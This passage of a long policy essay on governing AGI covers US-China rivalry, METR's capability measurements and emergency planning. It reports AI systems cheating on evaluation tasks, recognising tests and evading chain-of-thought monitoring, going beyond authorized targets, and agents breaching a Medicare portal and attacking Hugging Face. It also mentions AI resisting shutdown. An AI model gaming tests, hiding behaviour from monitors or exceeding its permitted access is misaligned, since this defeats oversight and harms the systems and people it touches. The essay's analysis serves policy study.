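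The main objection is that rivals cannot see when a project has crossed a red line. Planes and missiles are fairly easy to count, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is not, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. From outside, a data center running a dangerous self-improvement loop may look much like one answering customers' questions.

Suppose Chinese analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that an American project has begun such a loop. They see a sudden jump in its electricity use, which they would expect 80 percent of the time if the loop had begun and 30 percent if it hadn't. Their estimate should rise to about 23 percent. If China attacked on this evidence, it would be wrong about three times in four. If it waited for better evidence, the project might finish first. Deterrence would be safer if each country let the other inspect its work, but a secret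 project would make that harder.

### What is known about Beijing's control

A deal or a standoff with China would work only if Beijing could restrain Chinese labs. Most of them are companies, as in the United States. The hedge fund High-Flyer backs DeepSeek, and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is publicly traded.

Beijing has more formal power over Chinese AI companies than Washington has over American labs. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules, and many must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the internet regulator. A 2017 law obliges Chinese organizations to help the state's intelligence work. State investors have bought small special stakes in subsidiaries of some technology companies, including Alibaba. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*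 (Belfield, 2024), a draft of a national AI law would have singled out models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

Many of these powers concern what companies offer the public. It is much less clear whether officials decide what the labs train, or whether they would learn of a dangerous model before its release. Beijing could probably stop a lab if it decided to, since the companies have few ways to resist, but it might not notice in time that it needed to.

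China's intentions matter as much as its capabilities. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which fits its official emphasis on applying AI quickly. If they are right, an American crash program meant to win a race with China could start that race. Forethought suggests that China might respond by merging its own labs, perhaps faster and more efficiently than the United States.

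Americans could also start a race by mistake. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that several Manhattan Project scientists later believed wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their work less cautious. She adds that Western observers have often overestimated Chinese AI. She would therefore keep the analysts who track China strictly separate from the people building AGI, who might exaggerate the threat to justify working faster.

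### What these critics would do instead

Forethought thinks the number of projects matters less than whether the government oversees them well. If there were several, the government could require labs to get a central body's approval before training any much more capable model, which would keep them from cutting corners to beat one another. It could also require the leading lab to sell access to models nearly as good as its best at a low price. Forethought also suggests making that lab sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. If Larkfield used 10²⁸ operations to train its best model, for example, a competitor could buy one trained with 10²⁷.

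This last rule would limit Larkfield's lead, but it would also put the weights of powerful models in more places where spies could steal them. The case for several projects is strongest if the government can protect them all and make competing labs slow down together. Amodei's waiting period, if Congress made it law, would be a good test of the second condition. If the labs kept evading it, the case for merging them would become stronger.

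Forethought also describes a single project with much less power. It would only do the initial training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. The government would control the most dangerous stage of development without becoming the only supplier of AI. Supporting this arrangement would require evidence that the project shared its models even when it had a military reason to keep them.

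Belfield proposes a public-private partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. Aschenbrenner would also include allies, but Belfield's partnership would start as a pilot and receive more money only as the pilot showed results. It would later absorb the remaining projects and seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that it could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one country or by big technology companies. For example, allied governments with real votes could object to an order that American officials were afraid to refuse.

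Access to advanced chips would be the main incentive for countries to take part. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The United States and its allies could therefore deny chips to countries that refused to regulate frontier AI. Belfield also proposes an international agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to monitor participating countries' rules.

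Once the partnership absorbed the other projects, it would itself be a single Western project, which is a drawback for these critics, and it would need strong internal checks. Belfield also says these institutions may take years or decades to build, which is too slow if AGI is close. The pilot would provide useful evidence, especially if the US government let its allies block something it badly wanted to do. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines the wider idea of several governments developing AGI together, although Forethought does not currently plan to continue that work.

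Other critics, such as Katzke and Futerman, want an international agreement not to build superintelligence, with a way to verify that countries comply. A single project might make a halt easier to enforce, because the government could stop it with one order. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a single project could also set one threshold for pausing without the risk that a less careful American lab would pull ahead. The government would still have to keep other companies from training frontier models, and Forethought warns that pausing might be politically harder for a project created to beat China, even with a larger lead.

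The case for a halt becomes stronger if safety research falls behind. Hastings-Woodhouse would watch whether models keep deceiving their developers or cheating on their training tasks, and whether the fixes still work as models grow. She doubts that anyone will write a watertight safety case for very advanced models before developers can train them. If she is right, her rules would require the project to stop and wait.

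A halt would also need reliable verification. Hastings-Woodhouse describes chips that would need a license to operate, and others that could not be linked into large clusters. She cites one estimate that a concerted effort could produce convincing prototypes of programmable controls in about 18 months, but also a RAND finding that such technology might take several years to develop and deploy. Rivals have worked together on verification before. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to monitor a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests, while they were still competing to build better weapons. A similar trial at American and Chinese data centers could show whether inspectors can find a deliberately hidden training run.

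## What governments cannot see about AI capabilities

Officials cannot yet verify what Chinese labs are training, and they know little about American labs too. They rely mostly on tests of released models, what companies choose to publish, and incidents that somebody happened to notice.

### What the tests measure

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. Philanthropies provide most of its money and the labs give it free computing credits, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. METR rates a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with an eight-hour horizon may finish such a task in minutes.

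METR runs the model on a large set of tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If *H* is the horizon and *t* is the time a person needs, the model's chance of success is roughly:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(H/t)))

The number *b* sets how quickly a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *H*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, is eight hours and *b* is 0.6, the model would complete 86 percent of one-hour tasks and 23 percent of 32-hour tasks. It would succeed at least 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to about 1.6 hours.

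The method needs tasks that the model fails, and METR is running out of them. In January, METR (2026) introduced a set of 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person at least eight hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Switching to the new set also raised GPT-5's measured horizon from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, METR could not tell how much further its abilities went.

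In June 2026 METR had a worse problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or breaks a task's rules instead of solving the task. The result depended almost entirely on how METR (2026) treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
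|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure could make the model look weaker than it is. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. An official who relied on the first figure would think Sol could do about a day and a half of skilled work, while one who relied on the third would think it could do nearly seven weeks of it.

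METR instead judged from OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond existing models and could not fully automate AI research. The judgment is reasonable, but it relies on OpenAI's own data and assumes that progress has been steady. OpenAI also had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions based on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its findings, and it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

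Some critics reject the measure altogether. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues mainly that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed too few people, many of them its own peers. A computer can score the tasks, they seldom require careful use of limited resources, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. None involves working with or against other agents. Witkin concludes that the graph shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace professional workers. That goes too far, because a model that can do a week of programming is more useful than one that can do only an hour. But the criticism is a good reason not to assume that a model with a one-week horizon can replace an employee for a week.

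METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). They did much worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

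ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a model into an unfamiliar game without instructions, has similar problems. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, Astra scored 62.7 percent under the standard rules, which erase its reasoning after every move, and 99.9 percent when it could keep that reasoning. The standard rules make it easier to compare companies' models, but the higher score may be closer to what a customer or a hacker could get out of Astra, so a government worried about misuse needs to know both scores.

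### Models that outsiders have not tested

Labs use their best models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them. N+'s *¿En Qué Consiste el Problema del Milenio 'Navier Stokes'?* reports that OpenAI had been training a new internal model since August 28, 2026. On September 1, the company heard rumors that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, and it put the model to work on the remaining ones. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) recounts that after about 88 hours, the model's agents had a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

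OpenAI announced the proof on September 8 in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The company described the model behind it as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra," according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. Astra had launched only five days earlier, on September 3. Customers who got access that day were therefore using OpenAI's second-best model, and anyone who judged the company by its products was already underestimating its capabilities.

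It is not publicly known whether OpenAI told any US official about the internal model before it announced the proof. News accounts of the announcement do not mention notice to officials, and federal rules no longer required it. OpenAI may have briefed officials privately, but when a government depends on private briefings, the company decides what to tell it and when.

METR's study of Anthropic gives a better idea of how much outsiders miss. METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*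 reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

Anthropic had earlier published an estimate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. METR's estimate, based on the same index of test scores, rose to 1.9 once it included those three internal models. They also made it very hard to argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate, which one could still argue with only the public models, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

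According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to have much stronger protection against theft and close monitoring of its own AI development if AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August Anthropic reported that it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. METR later compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

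An official who read only Anthropic's August report would have had the wrong impression of the leading lab within weeks of the report's publication. METR's report corrected this but is hard to check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to verify but argued that the missing details could help other labs speed up. His reason for keeping the details from competitors is fair, but it is much weaker when applied to officials with security clearances.

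### How fast AI is improving

In METR's January data, the time horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the full series, which starts in 2019, but about every 89 days since 2024. A planner projecting two years ahead from the 12 hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 would get a horizon of about 158 hours (four working weeks) at the slower rate and about 3,600 hours (nearly two working years) at the faster one.

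The faster rate is based on a shorter period and fewer models, so part of the difference could be due to chance. According to Faisal, METR's November update supports an intermediate rate, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the same planner would expect a horizon of about seven working months. If that is right, a plan made for four-week tasks would fail badly.

Even people who study AI capabilities closely have underestimated them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR staff member revisits forecasts for 2026 made on January 14 and finds that, a month later, those on software engineering already look much too conservative. Official assessments also struggle to keep up. An international panel backed by 30 countries published a report for policymakers in January 2025 and had to issue an early update the same year. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report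 can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl note that the best score on one very difficult set of expert questions had risen from about 5 percent to about 25 percent between the report and the update.

Forecasts of AGI differ by more than 20 years. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, has AI automating AI research during 2027 and reaching superintelligence around the end of that year. The group presented this as one plausible path, and some of its members expected it to take longer. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which the median expert on a panel of AI experts expected AGI in 2050.

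The two groups were partly forecasting different things. The first big milestone in *AI 2027* is a system that can do the work of an AI company's best programmers, faster and in many copies. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a system better than 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, including judges and diplomats as well as programmers. Its median date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel's median estimate put at 80 percent likely. A third definition gives an even earlier date than *AI 2027*. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that people may one day date the creation of AGI to around then, and perhaps to Astra.

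Definitions cannot explain the whole gap, however. If AI took over programming in 2027 and mastered every other desk job in 2050, the two milestones would be 23 years apart. People who expect an intelligence explosion think the second would follow within a year or two. The disagreement is about whether skill at tasks a computer can check will carry over to work that requires judgment.

The best evidence for slower progress comes from inside the companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. It finds that the tasks models can handle are much shorter in real research than in METR's tests. The length of task that AI could do at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate also grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

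Naam's data and METR's findings at Anthropic conflict less than they seem to. METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant and seldom let it work entirely alone. An assistant that needs frequent help can still speed up a whole company. METR attributes about 80 percent of Anthropic's speed-up to AI, though it considers that number very uncertain. Naam is probably right that AI cannot yet run a long research project, but a government that looked only at how long AI can work alone could miss much of the speed-up.

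### Whether a model behaves the same outside a test

Testers also want to know what a model tends to do, which is harder to establish than what it can do. A model may recognize that it is being tested, which developers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would elsewhere. OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, than in GPT-6 Astra, according to its safety report as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

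OpenAI also monitors the reasoning its models write down as they work, which can reveal a plan before a model acts on it. It reports that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded this monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests. Monitoring can still catch some bad behavior, especially if it covers the model's actions as well as its reasoning. But if models keep getting better at evading it, the absence of detected bad behavior will become weaker evidence that a model is safe.

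Suppose the hypothetical Larkfield tests a model in 1,000 situations where it could break into a computer it has no permission to use, and it never does. If the tests resemble real use, Larkfield can be 95 percent confident that the model would misbehave in less than 0.3 percent of such situations. Now suppose the model recognizes 950 of the situations as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 50 results are informative, so Larkfield can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 6 percent. Larkfield might not know which figure applies.

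OpenAI reported a perfect score of this kind in September. In one of its tests, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The improvement may be real, but later that month OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters. An official who took the first result to mean the problem was solved would have been wrong about the next model.

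GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehavior somewhat reassured METR, because it showed that OpenAI could detect misbehavior and would report it. METR would worry more if future models showed much less misbehavior, since they might have learned to hide it. A government tester who sees a model only shortly before release could not tell whether it misbehaves less or hides it better. METR thinks telling the difference would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

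### How far behind China is

Estimates of the American lead over China range from a few months to more than a year. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. President Trump's figure of about a year is near the top of that range. Anyone relying on a single number for the whole field can also miss a much smaller lead in one area, such as hacking, where Chinese systems had already caught up on two tests.

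An estimate like Epoch's compares the scores of released models. Anyone can study a Chinese or American model whose developer publishes the weights, but outsiders cannot study one the developer keeps to itself. The Anthropic study shows how much this can matter. The true American lead is larger than the public scores suggest if American labs hold back more than Chinese labs do, and smaller if Chinese labs hold back more.

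A lead measured in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. Suppose the best Chinese model scores 10 points below the best American one. If American models gain 15 points a year, China is eight months behind. If the Americans double their pace to 30 points a year, the same 10-point gap equals only four months. Officials who saw only the number of months could panic because China seemed to have halved the gap, even though its models were still 10 points behind.

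None of these estimates covers everything that would matter in a conflict. Test scores do not show how many copies of a model a country can run or whether its armed forces know how to use it. A lead of several months could also disappear in a day if someone stole the weights of one American model, and the victims might not notice the theft at first.

### How slowly bad news reaches the state

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an AI agent to research medical spending in Australia. The agent got into a government website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, and retrieved files that were not public. There is no evidence that it saw patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident on September 23 (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Some have described it as the first known case of an AI system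 breaching a government network (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*).

Albanese dated the intrusion to June 18 and OpenAI's notice to September 10, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. That makes 84 days, but it mixes time zones. The agent got in early on June 19 in Australia, so the delay was really 83 days. The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, from which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened:

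| Stage | Australian dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the intrusion to OpenAI's internal record of it | June 19 to August 12 | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency | August 12 to September 10 | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | September 10 to 19 | 9 |

OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs, which it had begun doing partly because of the attack on Hugging Face in July. Without that attack, it might have found the intrusion much later or not at all. The 54-day delay was therefore mainly a failure of monitoring, and a stricter reporting law would not have shortened it because OpenAI had not yet noticed the intrusion.

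A law could have shortened the next stage by requiring OpenAI to notify the agency within three days of recording the incident. Australia would then have known by August 15, 26 days earlier than it did. Albanese told Sam Altman that the company had taken "way too long."

The government was slow as well. OpenAI wrote to a public inbox for security tips, and nobody at the agency noticed the email until the following afternoon. Staff then spent several days confirming the flaw and told the national signals intelligence agency on September 15. A company that finds its agent inside a government computer should do more than email a public inbox, but the government could also have given AI companies a number to call at any hour.

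The Hugging Face attack came to light much faster because the victim noticed it. OpenAI's agents attacked from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. That was nine days after the attack began, compared with up to 54 days for Medicare, but still four days after the public learned of the attack. OpenAI did not stop the attack in time even though about 700 agents took part, by METR's later count.

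OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had also probed US government websites during the summer, according to the Associated Press. Americans know less about that delay because the federal government has apparently not published a record as detailed as Australia's. It could publish when each agency learned of each incident, as Australia did, which would show whether companies or agencies were causing most of the delay.

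These incidents caused limited harm, and nobody had to respond within hours. The same delays would be far more dangerous if an agent had copied itself to outside computers or entered a system that controls a power grid. In an intelligence explosion, 83 days could also be long enough for a lab to train a much better model.

### What could be found out and what could not

With access similar to METR's, the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could tell officials which unreleased models exist, how well each scores and how much the staff use it. Officials could see the results without redactions and would not need to publish anything a competitor could use. Regular reports of internal test scores would help settle how fast the labs are progressing, though each company would have to use the same tests over many years.

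Reporting rules would help the government learn of an incident sooner after a company discovers it. They work best alongside requirements for companies to monitor their own agents, because the longest part of the Medicare delay came before OpenAI knew about the incident. American officials would learn little about China from either measure. There they depend on spies, public models, and any inspections Beijing might one day accept.

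Better tests could improve estimates of what models can do on long tasks. They would be expensive for a nonprofit but cheap for a government. For example, if testers wanted 100 new tasks that each take an expert 100 hours, paying five people $150 an hour to do each one would cost $7.5 million. The bigger problem is time, since the new tasks might be too easy for models within a year.

Some questions would remain open even if officials could see everything the labs have. Nobody knows how well a model that excels at programming will learn to choose a research direction, whether a model that behaves well in every test would also behave well with real power, or how long AI will keep speeding up AI research. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and has little confidence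 in that conclusion. McCandlish, who has seen more of the evidence than any official, also finds it hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

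## Planning for AGI when forecasts conflict

Officials cannot wait for forecasters to agree on when AGI will arrive, and they may not need to, because some preparations make sense whether it arrives in 2028 or 2050. Others make sense only if it is close. To tell which are which, officials need some idea of what could go wrong and what drawbacks each remedy would have.

### Five problems and their remedies

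In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a list of five hard problems that AGI would create for national security. A month later, Mitre (2025) explained them to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. He asked what the government would do if a lab announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. He claimed only that this was plausible and serious enough to plan for, not that he knew when it might happen.

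The first national security problem AGI could pose is a wonder weapon, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back. The second is a broad shift in what makes countries powerful. For example, AGI might give forces that hide an advantage over forces that search, and the countries that adopt it well could gain more than the country that invents it. Third, AGI could guide nonexperts through making dangerous weapons. Fourth, an AI could become an independent actor that pursues aims its makers did not intend and resists being shut down. The fifth problem is instability, because the race to AGI could start a war before anyone has built it.

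In a June 2025 talk with the same title, Mitre stressed that progress on one problem could make another worse, according to the research firm NSI (2025). The table gives an illustrative example for each problem.

| Problem | A possible remedy | What the remedy could worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | Help American labs go faster | Instability, because rivals would feel more threatened |
| Systemic shifts | Put AI throughout the armed forces quickly | The danger of independent AI, because more systems would run with little supervision |
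| Empowered nonexperts | Restrict access to capable models | Systemic shifts, because allies and businesses would adopt AI more slowly |
| Independent AI | Pause training until the safety work is done | Wonder weapons, if a rival does not pause |
| Instability | Let rivals inspect data centers | Wonder weapons, if the inspectors steal secrets |

A government therefore cannot do everything on the list. It has to decide which danger worries it most and how much of the others it will accept.

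### A worked decision

Suppose a government must choose between acting early and waiting. The numbers here are invented. If the government acts early, the country loses 20. If it waits and AGI comes soon, the country loses 100, all of which early action would have prevented. If it waits and AGI comes late, the country loses nothing.

If *p* is the probability that AGI comes soon, the expected loss from waiting is 100*p*. The loss from acting is 20 whether or not AGI comes soon, so acting is the better choice when *p* is above 20 percent. A government that puts the probability at 15 percent should wait, with an expected loss of 15.

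Now suppose the government can run a warning test before it decides. The test raises an alarm 80 percent of the time if AGI is coming soon, and 30 percent of the time if it isn't. The chance of an alarm is:

0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.375

After an alarm, the probability that AGI is coming soon rises to 0.12 / 0.375, or 32 percent, and the government should act. Without one, it falls to 0.03 / 0.625, or 4.8 percent, and the government should wait. The expected cost is now:

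0.375 × 20 + 0.625 × 4.8 = 10.5

The test reduces the expected loss by 4.5, even though it gives many false alarms. But suppose early action also provokes a rival into speeding up its own program, so acting carries a loss of 35 instead of 20. Acting is then worthwhile only if the probability is above 35 percent. An alarm raises the probability to just 32 percent, so the government would wait whatever the test showed, and the test would be worthless even though the forecast hasn't changed.

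The next table shows what three governments with different forecasts should do if they all have the same test.

| Cost of acting | Forecast of 5 percent | Forecast of 15 percent | Forecast of 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Act | Act | Act |
| 20 | Wait | Act only after an alarm | Act |
| 35 | Wait | Wait | Act only after an alarm |

All three should take the measure with the smallest downside, even though one thinks early AGI is ten times as likely as another does. Much of the dispute about AGI policy is therefore about the downsides of acting, as well as about when AGI will arrive. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 could still oppose a government-led project because it might provoke China. Better tests could win support even from someone who expects AGI in 2050.

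The example assumes that an alarm comes early enough for the government to act on it. If securing the labs takes a year, the government needs at least a year's warning. If acting after an alarm could avert only half of the loss, the expected loss would be 20 + 0.32 × 50 = 36, more than the 32 expected from waiting.

Waiting can also have benefits that the example leaves out. A Lawfare reply to Aschenbrenner points out that another decade before AGI would allow more time for safety research and for building trust between countries. This is a good reason to delay measures that are hard to reverse, such as merging the labs, but not to delay planning, which takes few resources and is easy to revise.

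### Delay or proceed

Aschenbrenner (2024) imagines someone having to decide whether to delay a training run in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Safety researchers want the delay, but intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights and is close behind.

Suppose the hypothetical Larkfield faces this choice, again with invented numbers. Losing control of its AI and losing the race to China would each do 100 units of harm. If Larkfield proceeds now, it has a 10 percent chance of losing control. Three months of safety work would cut that to 4 percent, reducing expected harm by 6 units. The delay would also raise China's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, adding 20 units of expected harm, but only if China has stolen the weights. Delaying is therefore better if the probability of theft is below 6/20, or 30 percent.

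Better intelligence might not settle the matter, because two officials could agree that the chance of theft was 40 percent and still disagree about what to do. An official who gave both disasters the same weight would proceed. One who thought losing to China was only half as bad as losing control would delay, because that official's threshold is 60 percent.

The calculation also assumes that China could control what it had stolen. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar scenario. A leading American lab plans to stop for at least a few months because its safeguards aren't ready. A foreign power then steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and hurries to build stronger systems from them. It may lose control of those systems, which would harm Americans too. If so, an American lab that cut corners to stay ahead would add the danger of its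 own unsafe systems without removing the danger from the foreign ones.

Officials could also hold the run for two weeks while investigators looked for signs of theft. The delay would use less than a sixth of the three months and might show whether a theft had occurred, though skilled spies may leave little evidence. Officials would have to consider whether the report was false, since a rival might want to frighten an American lab into skipping its safety work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a workshop where one speaker defined AGI by this kind of deception, calling sufficiently advanced systems "deception machines" that could keep governments in a lasting fog of war.

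Wasil and his co-authors conclude that a government has few options once the weights are stolen, so most of the preparation for this scenario should go into preventing theft. Prevention is probably also the best answer to Aschenbrenner's dilemma. A government that protects the weights early is less likely to face the choice, and if it does, officials will have better reason to doubt reports of a theft.

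### When a hedge looks like an attack

The risk of provoking a rival is hard to estimate because it depends on how the rival interprets what it sees. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, the technologist Eric Drexler argues that what one country considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another. Suppose the United States moves Larkfield's researchers to a guarded site only to protect them from spies. Chinese analysts would see leading scientists disappear from public view and soldiers surround a data center. They could reasonably suspect a weapons program, and they would expect the United States to deny it whether or not it existed.

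RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. If the advantage of being first is greater than the perceived risks of haste, both countries tend to accelerate. If the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. For simplicity, the model assumes that both countries have the same information and see the same benefits and risks. If Drexler is right, this assumption makes cooperation look easier than it is. Washington might sincerely think the risks are too great while Beijing thinks Washington is bluffing.

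Drexler also thinks that some uncertainty helps keep the peace. No country can be confident of winning an AI race, because nobody knows what the next systems will do, what rivals have stolen or how new weapons would perform in war. This gives leaders a reason to be careful. On this view, better intelligence could be dangerous, because a government that became sure it was losing might take extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones.

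Uncertainty can also push countries to race. Abraham and her co-authors note that in earlier arms races, countries unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions built up their forces to avoid being exploited. Uncertainty probably encourages restraint only when leaders fear the race itself at least as much as they fear their rival.

Drexler's practical proposals depend less on this question. He wants rivals to begin with joint work on verification methods, safety standards and defensive uses of AI. They could keep competing meanwhile, and turn toward defense later if the dangers became clearer. In the worked example, these steps would be among the cheap measures, and they might also make other measures less provocative.

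### Agreed triggers and emergency plans

A trigger is a rule, agreed in advance, that a certain event will lead to a certain response. For example, the government might agree to send guards and inspectors to Larkfield within two weeks if independent testers found that AI had doubled the speed of the lab's research. People with different forecasts can agree on such a rule more easily than on what to do today. A skeptic who expects no such doubling for 20 years gives up little by agreeing.

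Wasil and his co-authors recommend that the government set triggers for its emergency plans. The Federation of American Scientists suggests basing these triggers on AI capabilities such as automating much of research and development, working alone for long periods or contributing to military decisions. It considers these better warning signs than scores on academic tests.

So far the labs have done more with triggers than the government has, and their experience shows that a trigger a company judges for itself may fail just when it would be hardest to obey. In August 2026, Anthropic did not believe it had reached its own threshold for stronger security, but Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it has. An outside judge would help, though it would still be difficult to measure whether a threshold had been reached.

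Wasil and colleagues divide emergency planning into detection, escalation and response. To detect threats, officials could interview researchers at the top three to five developers every month, station auditors inside the companies and run a hotline for worried employees. Interviews would help because researchers often notice a new capability before anyone has formally tested it. Under the reporting rules of the time, a company that noticed something alarming outside a formal safety test might not have had to tell the government.

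Escalation is easier to overlook. A junior official might receive an alarming report and not know whom to tell, or might tell a superior who didn't understand why it mattered, because a model that is good at AI research sounds much less frightening than one that can design a virus. Wasil and his co-authors therefore recommend an emergency preparedness office with both technical and national security experts, simple flowcharts, contact lists and regular drills. Two incidents in 2026 support this advice. Amazon took its warning about Anthropic's model to the Treasury secretary, and OpenAI reported its agent's intrusion into the Medicare website to a public inbox.

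Their response plan is much more drastic. In the first 48 hours after signs of an intelligence explosion, the government would halt development of the dangerous system, secure its weights and bring together AI and national security experts. They think the United States would probably nationalize AI development over the following weeks to years and seek an arrangement with other major countries. An emergency plan could thus give supporters of state control what they have not won through ordinary politics. Opponents of nationalization have good reason to help write the plan, so that a temporary halt doesn't become a permanent takeover by default.

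The plans would also have to be consistent with each other. A rule to halt when a model becomes dangerous conflicts with a rule to speed up when China catches up, and both could apply on the same day. Officials should decide beforehand which rule takes priority, because during a crisis each agency would probably follow its own.

Wasil and colleagues found in 2024 that AI was missing from the National Preparedness Report, the government's review of how ready the country is for disasters. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists reported that the government still had no robust contingency plans for future AI systems that pose risks across society.

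### Workshops

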